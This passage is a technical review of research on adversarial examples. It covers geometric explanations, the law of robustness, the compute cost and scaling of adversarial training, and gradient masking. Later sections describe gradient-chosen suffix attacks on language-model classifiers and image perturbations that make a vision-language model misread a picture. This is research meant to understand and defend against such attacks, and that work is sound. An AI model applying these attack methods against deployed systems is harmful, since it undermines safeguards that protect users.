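Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on artificial data. Each example is a random point on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space. The spheres have the same centre but radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which one the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

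They then searched for mistakes with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so that the correct label never changes. On average, a mistake lay only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no mistakes.

The cause is concentration of measure. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Almost all of the sphere's area therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call north. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around a pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the area reaches down to a latitude of 78.5 degrees. In 500 dimensions it reaches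 down to about 6 degrees, and the average point is only about 0.10 from an error.

For a classifier with error rate $\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, the largest possible average distance to an error is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained three network designs on different amounts of data, and all of them came close to this limit.

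The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues obtained one by training a network whose units square their inputs, a design that suits spheres, on 50 million points. When they trained the same design on one million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but it had adversarial examples.

### Pictures as points in a cube

Pictures do not lie on a sphere. If colour values run from 0 to 1, every picture is a point in a cube with one dimension per value. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube. Let $f_c$ be the share of the cube that a classifier labels as class $c$, and assume it is at most one half. Let $U_c$ be the highest density of the class's pictures, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. Then a random picture of class $c$ is either mislabelled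 or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a picture with another label, with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\Big[1-\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-f_c) + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big)\Big].$$

Suppose ten classes divide the cube equally and each class's pictures are spread evenly over its share, so that $f_c = 0.1$ and $U_c = 10$. With the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5, at least 94% of pictures are mislabelled or vulnerable. This budget is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

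Real photographs are far from evenly spread through the cube, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and almost every point in the cube looks like random noise. With the same classifier, the guarantee disappears once the pictures of a class occupy less than about 0.6% of the cube, because $U_c$ is then too large. The theorem is also weak for the maximum norm. At 8/255, it guarantees only that 13% of evenly spread pictures are mislabelled or vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues note that a better proof could not raise this figure much. For example, a classifier that uses a single colour value and switches labels at 0.5 is vulnerable only when that value is within 0.031 of 0.5.

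Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding dimensions does not in itself make robustness harder to achieve. If every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the picture has four times as many dimensions. Its Euclidean length doubles, but so does the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so classifying the digits robustly is no harder. The enlarged digits have 3,136 values, slightly more than CIFAR-10 pictures, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs.

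### Measuring concentration in real datasets

Concentration can explain the failures of image classifiers only if it is strong enough in real pictures. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure it in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They looked for a set of pictures at least as large as a real network's set of errors, but with as few other pictures as possible within the perturbation budget. If such a set exists, concentration alone does not force a classifier with that error rate to be more vulnerable than one whose errors are exactly that set.

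Their search relies on pictures forming dense clusters. They covered the densest clusters with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. Most pictures are then far enough inside a box that a small change cannot move them out. The table compares the best error sets they found with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

| Dataset and budget (maximum norm) | Best set found, no attack | Best set found, under attack | Trained network, no attack | Trained network, under attack |
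|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 1.35% wrong | 8.28% wrong | 1.20% wrong | 10.70% wrong |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% wrong | 29.21% wrong | 12.70% wrong | 52.96% wrong |

On handwritten digits, the network was close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration accounts for at most about 29 of the 53 percentage points, and perhaps fewer, since a better search might find a set with fewer pictures nearby. Concentration hardly matters for Euclidean changes. A set containing 5.14% of the CIFAR-10 pictures grew to only 5.83% at a budget of 0.49, while the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues got 29% of pictures wrong at 0.5.

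Gilmer and colleagues had already found a similar gap on handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors that contained 1% of the pictures and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

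Robust networks have since come closer to the estimated limit. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies 6.4% of clean pictures and 24.7% of attacked ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set of possible errors that would give rates of 5.94% and 18.13%. But their method only shows that such a set exists, and a classifier with those errors might be very hard to learn.

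### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Such a classifier might also need a very large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the number of parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x'.$$

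A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the steepest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Suppose a network should output +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and its decision switches at 0. If it outputs +1 for a picture, flipping the decision requires changing the picture by a distance of at least $1/L$.

The theorem concerns $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and a family of functions with $p$ parameters. The labels contain some noise, with average variance $\sigma^2$. If a function fits the training labels with an average squared error of at most $\sigma^2 - m$, it must have fitted part of the noise. With high probability, every such function in the family satisfies

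$$L \;\ge\; \text{constant} \times \frac{m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072. About 50,000 parameters are enough just to fit the data, since solving $n$ equations generally takes $n$ unknowns. With that many parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 55. It falls to about 10 with 1.5 million parameters, and reaches 1 only at 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The theorem assumes inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Ignoring the other factors, a network with 50,000 parameters could therefore misclassify an image after a change of length 0.018. With 154 million parameters, the bound no longer rules out a network that withstands changes of length 1.

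The proof again uses concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant has almost the same value nearly everywhere. If the labels are random, half +1 and half −1, such a function is unlikely to be close to +1 on even one example labeled +1 and also close to −1 on even one labeled −1. The probability that a given function fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, again up to logarithmic factors. The family is likely to contain a function that fits all the examples only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound above.

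The bound is nearly the best possible. A function with $n(d+1)$ parameters can store every training example and its label, and place a smooth bump at each example with its height set by the label. Random points on a sphere are far enough apart that the bumps do not overlap. This function fits the training data robustly, but it only memorises them and may be useless on new pictures.

Several assumptions limit what the theorem says about real networks.

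- The parameters cannot be astronomically large, and the function must change smoothly as they change. For networks with three layers, Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound fails if the parameters have no such limit. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up the two-layer case.
- The inputs must come from a distribution with strong concentration, or from a mixture of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extend the law to other kinds of data.
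- The network must fit the training labels more closely than the noise allows an honest predictor to do. Stopping the training earlier avoids the conclusion, which Bubeck and Sellke connect to the success of early stopping against robust overfitting.

The theorem also concerns the function's steepest point anywhere in the input space, and a function can be very steep in a few places but nearly flat around most pictures. Having enough parameters does not by itself make a network robust.

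### Effective dimension

The figure of 154 million comes from counting all 3,072 colour values as independent directions, but photographs vary in far fewer ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of $d$, and they prove this for data on certain curved surfaces. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions. On that estimate, a smooth fit would need only about 1 million parameters. The scale of the data matters too, because a surface with half the radius behaves as if it had four times as many dimensions.

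Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on 60,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a threshold of 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured accuracy on new pictures under maximum-norm attacks, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance.

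For ImageNet, they suggest that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. This assumes that the images have an effective dimension of around 1,000 or more. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which gives only 560 million parameters for 14 million images. The law therefore gives no reliable target size for photographs until someone settles their effective dimension.

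### Robust classifiers may have to be more complex

Bubeck and Sellke's law concerns fitting noisy training data. A robust classifier may also need to be more complex because the task itself is harder. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed two problems in which a robust classifier must be more complex for this reason.

In the first, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. A classifier that uses one feature is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. A classifier that adds up three features is right 51.5% of the time on clean data, but only 13% of the time under attack, because all three must then match the label. With 40,000 features, clean accuracy is above 99.99% and accuracy under attack is practically zero. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier avoids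 this conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. But rounding every feature to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes the attack, as in the similar problem of Schmidt and colleagues.

Rounding is a small addition, but Nakkiran's second problem requires a far more complex robust classifier. Each example contains a random string of bits $z$ and has the label $g(z)$, where the function $g$ is extremely hard to compute. One extra feature reveals the label, but its signal is no larger than the attacker's budget. A standard classifier reads this feature and is always right. An attacker can erase the feature, so a robust classifier must compute $g(z)$ from the bits. If $g$ is a random function of 100 bits, this could mean storing about $10^{30}$ answers.

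This suggests another explanation for the loss of clean accuracy. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier of any size is both accurate and robust. In Nakkiran's problems such a classifier exists, but simpler classifiers can't be both. Nakkiran considers this explanation more plausible for photographs, since people seem to classify them robustly. His examples prove that it is possible, though he admits that a function as hard as $g$ is unlikely to occur in nature.

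In a milder case, from the sphere experiments in 2,000 dimensions, the network with squaring units needs 2,000 hidden units to make no errors. With 1,000, its estimated error rate was below one in 100 million on both spheres. A network half the size needed to eliminate adversarial examples can therefore still be accurate enough for any ordinary test.

Evidence from image classifiers is less clear. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex models tended to be more robust to PGD, FGSM and two other gradient-based attacks. Making the model simpler could instead help against Pixle, an attack that uses only the network's output scores. Some of the gain against the gradient-based attacks may therefore come from gradients that are less useful to the attacker, a problem that Croce and Hein found in many published defences.

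### How widely a network's confident inputs spread

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but they mean the dimension of the network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which they define as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. Training can change this set, whereas the number of input values is fixed.

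To sample the set, they started with an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the probability of a class such as "cat", clipping colour values to the range from 0 to 1, until the probability passed 0.9. They repeated this from new noise to collect up to a million samples, then measured their dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

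$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If they vary in two directions, but nine times as much in one as in the other, the ratio is 1.2.

The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $k$ dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first with probability $1.1^{-k}$. That probability is 91% in one dimension and 15% in 20. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so for large sets the method gives only a lower bound.

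For a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For real photographs of one class, the figures were about 10 and 20, respectively. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similarly high figures, even when the text to match was a meaningless string of letters.

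Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this would make a network vulnerable. They replace the set with a $k$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the $d$-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then approximately

$$\frac{d-k}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{k/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Every dimension that the ellipsoid fills removes one direction in which the point can be far from it. In their simulation with $d = 3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that fills all dimensions. Two random points have an average squared distance of 512.

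Even a squared distance of 50 is much too far for an attacker, since a change of 8/255 in every colour value has a squared length of only about 3. The model explains why distances shrink as the dimension grows, but the distances it predicts are still too large for an attack. Salvatore and colleagues measured the distance directly in real networks. The squared distance from random noise to the set was about 600 for the networks with the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for those with the highest-dimensional sets. Distances from photographs were slightly smaller and correlated strongly with the distances from noise.

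They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness and found that the more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets. For the most robust ones, the participation ratio was about 250 and the neighbour estimate about 150, still far above the figures for photographs. Most of the sampled images looked like noise. But in a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140, produced recognisable pictures of a horse, a dog and a deer. Salvatore and colleagues found the same overall pattern in robust ImageNet networks.

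### Correlation, cause and the sampling method

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network must have lower-dimensional sets before it can be robust. The comparison of 18 networks fits this view, but it also fits the possibility that robustness shrinks the sets. Adversarial training pushes the "cat" set away from dogs, because a robust network must not call a photograph of a dog a cat after a small change to the image. The networks also differ in design, training data and size, any of which could affect both measures.

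The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also a problem. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of 0.6 to 0.7, while standard networks often give it 0.95 or more. The threshold therefore selects unusually confident answers from a robust network and ordinary ones from a standard network. Rescaling the output scores also changes a network's confidence but not its predicted labels. In a two-class network, doubling the scores raises a probability of 0.75 to 0.90, so more images reach the threshold while the true robust accuracy stays the same.

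The starting point also affects the measured dimension. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a standard network reaches 0.9 after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise and should have a ratio of about 3,060. That figure then mainly shows that random noise lies very close to every class. A robust network requires larger changes, which replace more of the original noise. The measured dimension and the distance from noise therefore partly measure the same thing, so the correlation between them supports the theory less than it seems to.

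Strictly speaking, the set has 3,072 dimensions for all of these networks. Their probabilities change continuously with the input, so a probability of 0.95 stays above 0.9 after any small enough change to the image, in any direction. The networks differ in how widely the sampled images spread. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce this spread. Researchers could test whether the spread causes the vulnerability by training a network to reduce it, without adversarial examples, and then attacking that network.

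## The computing cost of adversarial training

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into attacking the training images. The attack runs again for every batch because a perturbation that fooled the network earlier may not fool it after an update. A way to make networks robust without adversarial examples would therefore save most of the computation.

### The work in one training step

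Bartoldson and colleagues counted this work in forward passes for TRADES with ten PGD steps. A forward pass is one run of the network from the picture to the class scores. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute gradients. It takes about as much computation as two forward passes when the trainer needs gradients for the parameters, but only about as much as one when an attacker needs the gradient for the picture alone.

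| Part of the iteration | Standard training | TRADES with a ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the unaltered pictures, for use in the attack | none | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | none | 20 |
| Forward passes for the training loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the parameters | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

The last two rows double because TRADES compares the network's output on the attacked picture with its output on the unaltered one. In total, TRADES takes nine times as much computation as standard training. Plain adversarial training uses only the attacked picture, so with $k$ attack steps it takes as much computation as $2k+3$ forward passes. That is 7.7 times as much as standard training for ten steps and 5.7 times as much for the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used. The attack steps must run one after another, because each starts from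 the picture the previous one produced.

Larger networks and datasets require proportionally more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training a WideResNet with $N$ parameters on $D$ pictures takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations. The usual estimate for language models is $6ND$, where $D$ counts words or pieces of words. Using a parameter once takes a multiplication and an addition, so 27 forward passes would take 54 operations per parameter if each pass used each parameter once. The actual figure is about 145 times higher because these networks apply each parameter at many positions in the picture.

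### Shortcuts and catastrophic overfitting

The simplest way to reduce computation is to shorten the attack. With a single FGSM step, an iteration takes as much computation as five forward passes, 1.7 times the standard amount. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) describes several shortcuts. FastAT trains on single-step examples. FreeAT uses the gradients from each backward pass to update both the network's parameters and the attack on the picture. YOPO avoids most full backward passes by using an approximation based on the network's first layer.

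Single-step training often fails in a way researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within a short stretch of training, accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. Multi-step attacks then succeed even on the training images, unlike in the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues studied.

The network has learned to defeat the attack it trains against without becoming robust. Suppose the loss for one picture is 0.1. In the direction of the gradient, the loss rises to 3 at half the perturbation budget and falls back to 0.1 at the full budget. FGSM always takes the full step, so it lands where the loss is low and gives training nothing to correct. An attack with smaller steps finds the peak in between. Training can produce such a surface because the objective it minimises includes only the loss at the end of the single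 step.

Later methods try to keep the single step informative. GradAlign, for example, penalises the network when its gradients at nearby points point in different directions, which discourages the sharp bend in the example above. The penalty requires extra gradient computations, so it cancels part of the reduction in computing time.

### Defences that hid their gradients

Catastrophic overfitting is one form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards the perturbations that fool it. Some other defences also masked gradients, often without their designers noticing. Rounding the input makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, random changes to the input make the gradient noisy, and extremely confident outputs make it vanish. These defences add little computation because they don't run an attack during training, and ordinary PGD often fails against them.

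Attacks adapted to a particular defence removed much of this apparent robustness. An attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, average the gradient over many random draws, or search without gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. (Masking and real robustness can also occur together: the rounding layer that Schmidt and colleagues tested on handwritten digits blocks gradients but also gives real protection.)

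It therefore matters little that a new defence takes little compute to train until someone has designed an attack for it. PGD training has held up better. Stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by a few points, but lowered that of many gradient-masking defences to nearly zero.

### How robustness grows with computation

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much additional computation improves robustness on CIFAR-10, using more than 200 training runs that took over $10^{22}$ operations in total. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on pictures from seven settings of image generators. Each training set contained between 5 million and 100 million pictures, and with rare exceptions a network saw each picture only once.

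They measured the quality of the pictures by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures in the internal signals of another network. A lower FID is better, and a perfect generator would score 0. The seven settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}.$$

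The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is the minimum loss, which depends only on image quality. A separate linear fit converts the loss $L$ into accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$.

The study's best network had 366 million parameters and saw 500 million pictures, counting repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives a figure about one point lower than this PGD test. The formula predicted the result well, although the network was larger than any in the main fit and its training set included some real pictures. Training this classifier of tiny photographs in ten classes took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly 1/28 of the estimated training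 computation of Llama-7B, a language model from 2023.

The formula also showed that earlier researchers had divided their computation badly between network size and number of pictures. With good pictures, the two should grow at about the same rate. The previous record, 70.69% from 2023, came from a network with 267 million parameters. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more pictures reached 71.59%. Using a network half the best size for a given loss increases the training computation by only about 10%, and the smaller network needs less computation to process each new picture.

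According to the formula, ten times the computation of the best network would add only about 2.4 points of accuracy, and another factor of ten would add less than 2. However large the network and training set became, accuracy would level off near 84% with the best of the seven generators and near 90% with a perfect one.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their formula implies a network of about 3 trillion parameters and 45 trillion distinct images, all as good as real ones. The estimate is imprecise because accuracy barely rises with more computation at that scale. With the published values, the formula gives about 89% accuracy at $10^{30}$ operations and never reaches the human figure of 90.46%.

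The plateau is less certain than the diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three kinds of formula, and only two include a floor on the loss. In the second of these, the floor corresponds to about 87% accuracy for a perfect generator, not 90%. The formula without a floor predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% accuracy, at $10^{25}$ operations with existing pictures. That loss is already below the floor in the other two formulas, which predict 79% to 80% accuracy. No run came within a factor of 1,000 of $10^{25}$ operations, so the experiments cannot show which formula is right.

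*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) also fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and reached the same conclusion, that more computation alone will not solve the problem. The study is smaller, and its formula omits the quality of the training images, so it cannot separate the limits of a generator from those of adversarial training.

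Robust accuracy has risen slowly since then, which is consistent with the formula. The leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%, and Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, at 74.97%, are less than two points above the 2024 result. But neither result is a test of the forecast, which is for WideResNets trained with more computation.

### What people see in the attacked pictures

A floor in the loss could mean that some attacked pictures no longer have a correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. Three members of their research group and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled each attacked picture and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions.

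On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, around 25 points lower than their accuracy on the same pictures before the attack. If they had also correctly labelled all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, leaving about 9.5 points of error. About three of those points come from pictures that they also got wrong without an attack.

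Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of its four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a plausible object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. An ordinary network fails on changes that look like noise, so attacks on it rarely produce invalid pictures. To fool a robust network, the attacker has to change the features that people also use.

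Leaving the 727 pictures out of the benchmark raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. On this measure, the network is 17 points behind people instead of 26 points behind a perfect score. The usual test therefore overstates how much robust networks still need to improve, and a perfect score at 8/255 is probably impossible.

The corrected score is still not a fair replacement for the benchmark, because the researchers looked for invalid pictures only among the network's mistakes, and removing those could only raise its score. An attack on a different network would alter the pictures differently and make a different set invalid. The human accuracy is also an estimate, since nobody optimised the attacks to fool people. It came from three labellers in the same research group, so it only weakly confirms a plateau at 90%, and the close agreement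 between the two numbers may be partly luck.

### When the search itself is the obstacle

The scaling laws describe only one family of training methods, so a better algorithm might need far less computation. But Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that for some problems, no efficient algorithm in a broad class can find a robust classifier.

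They first showed that data are often not the main obstacle. For a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can identify one from relatively few examples. For instance, a classifier with 1,000 on-off settings has about $10^{301}$ candidate versions, but the number of examples needed to rule out the bad ones grows with the logarithm of that number, so roughly in proportion to 1,000. However, checking the candidates one by one would take far too long.

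They then constructed a two-class problem in which this difficulty is unavoidable for many algorithms. A simple, easily found linear classifier is accurate on clean data. A classifier that resists large perturbations also exists, and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it. Yet any algorithm in the statistical query model needs exponentially many steps to find a classifier that resists even small perturbations. An algorithm in this model can only request averages over the data, such as the average value of a feature in one class, and receives them with a small error. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent largely works this way, since each update uses a gradient averaged over a batch.

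This obstacle differs from those that Tsipras and colleagues and Schmidt and colleagues described, because a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to find it. The proof concerns a specially built distribution, though, and an algorithm outside the statistical query model might find the classifier. Nobody has shown that photographs have the same structure, and adversarial training does find partly robust classifiers for them. The result shows that robustness could require a lot of computation because of the problem itself, in which case better engineering would not remove that requirement.

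### Text classifiers

Computation plays a somewhat different role in text classification, where large pretrained models are the usual starting point. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models of many sizes for tasks such as recognising spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the more capable Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion. The attacker could add a short string to the end of a text, and the main attack used gradients to choose that string. Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies because of the attack.

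Model size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Giving the attacker more computation raised the success rate smoothly in every model family and task.

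In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from that pool and the clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more operations in total, because each round required more operations.

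Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classification. The narrow threat model may explain this. The attacker can only add a string to the end of the text, so a model can learn to ignore such strings without losing useful evidence. Tests with the string in other positions fit this explanation. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

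Howe and colleagues also compared how fast the two sides must increase their computation to keep the success rate at 2%. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to maintain that rate. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and if this trend continued, attacking would eventually require more computation than defending. This projection extrapolates from one kind of attack and one kind of defence. It also compares the computation for training a model once with computation that the attacker must repeat for each text.

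Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their public data in October 2026 to find out how the cost of defence grows with size. The analysis covers eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For each, Canale measured the computation that adversarial training needed to bring the attack success rate on spam down to 10% without lowering clean accuracy by more than two points. This cost grew as

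$$N^{0.60}, \quad \text{with a 95\% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent}.$$

A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation for its defence, which agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more operations in total. All Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so the computation for their original training grows in proportion to $N$. As a share of that computation, the defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On the other three tasks, the exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49.

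Canale registered the method before looking at the outcomes, which makes a selective analysis less likely. But the training procedure varied with model size, and no later analysis can correct for that. The smallest model got 60 rounds and the largest five, and in both cases the attack grew from 8 to 64 search steps over the course of training. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated the compute they used and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one procedure, but the exponent estimated from them alone could be anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87.

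The spam experiment used only two training runs per model size, and training and testing used the same type of attack. The growth also seemed to speed up at larger sizes, though not by a statistically significant amount, so the exponent may be too low for models larger than those tested. When training used random strings instead of optimised ones, no model reached the 10% target. The exponent therefore applies to one training method and one threat model, and is weak evidence about chatbots or image classifiers.

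### Updating fewer parameters

Some recent methods are designed to reduce the computation needed for robustness by changing less of an existing network. The sparse fine-tuning method of Wang and colleagues, from October 2026, starts with a transformer already trained to classify ImageNet images. It runs one pass of adversarial training to find the 5% of parameters in the main layers with the largest gradients, then limits the remaining adversarial training to them. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

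| Network | All parameters, clean | All parameters, AutoAttack | Sparse, clean | Sparse, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.04% | 41.16% | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| ViT-S | 83.09% | 40.53% | 78.13% | 38.47% |
| Swin-B | 72.00% | 35.92% | 67.37% | 33.20% |

The choice of parameters clearly matters. When Wang and colleagues trained only a random 5% of ViT-B, its accuracy under PGD was 11.92%, compared with 44.41% when they trained the parameters they had selected. The sparse version was slightly more robust under AutoAttack than the fully trained one on ViT-B. On the other two networks, the sparse version was two to three points less robust, and clean accuracy fell by 2.5 to 5 points. The paper's text describes the remaining gap in robustness as about one point, which is true of only some of the attacks.

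The method saves memory but not computation, which is the main burden of adversarial training. It stores gradients and running averages for only a few parameters instead of all of them, which reduced peak memory on ViT-B from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. Each training step took 1.114 seconds, almost the same as the 1.118 seconds for full adversarial training, because the method still runs the ten-step attack and the full backward pass. The memory saving is useful when a large network barely fits on the available hardware.

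### Spending computation on each answer

Another approach adds computation when the model is used, instead of during training. Some language models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made many attacks on text less successful. It helped much less against altered images. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed a reason: extra computation helps only if the model can already interpret the attacked input reasonably well.

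McDonald and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker altered a photograph of a football to make the model call it a cube. The prompt told the model to trust a written description over the image if the two disagreed. They added computation by repeating this description up to five times. They ran similar tests on the shape, colour and texture of objects in four pictures. The table gives the average number of PGD steps the attacker needed.

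| Adversarial training | Budget 16/255, no description | Budget 16/255, five repeats | Budget 64/255, no description | Budget 64/255, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | more than 100 | more than 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Extra computation helped the robust models most. But the prompt contained the correct answer, which a real user would not have. The attacker also usually still succeeded at the larger budget after more steps.

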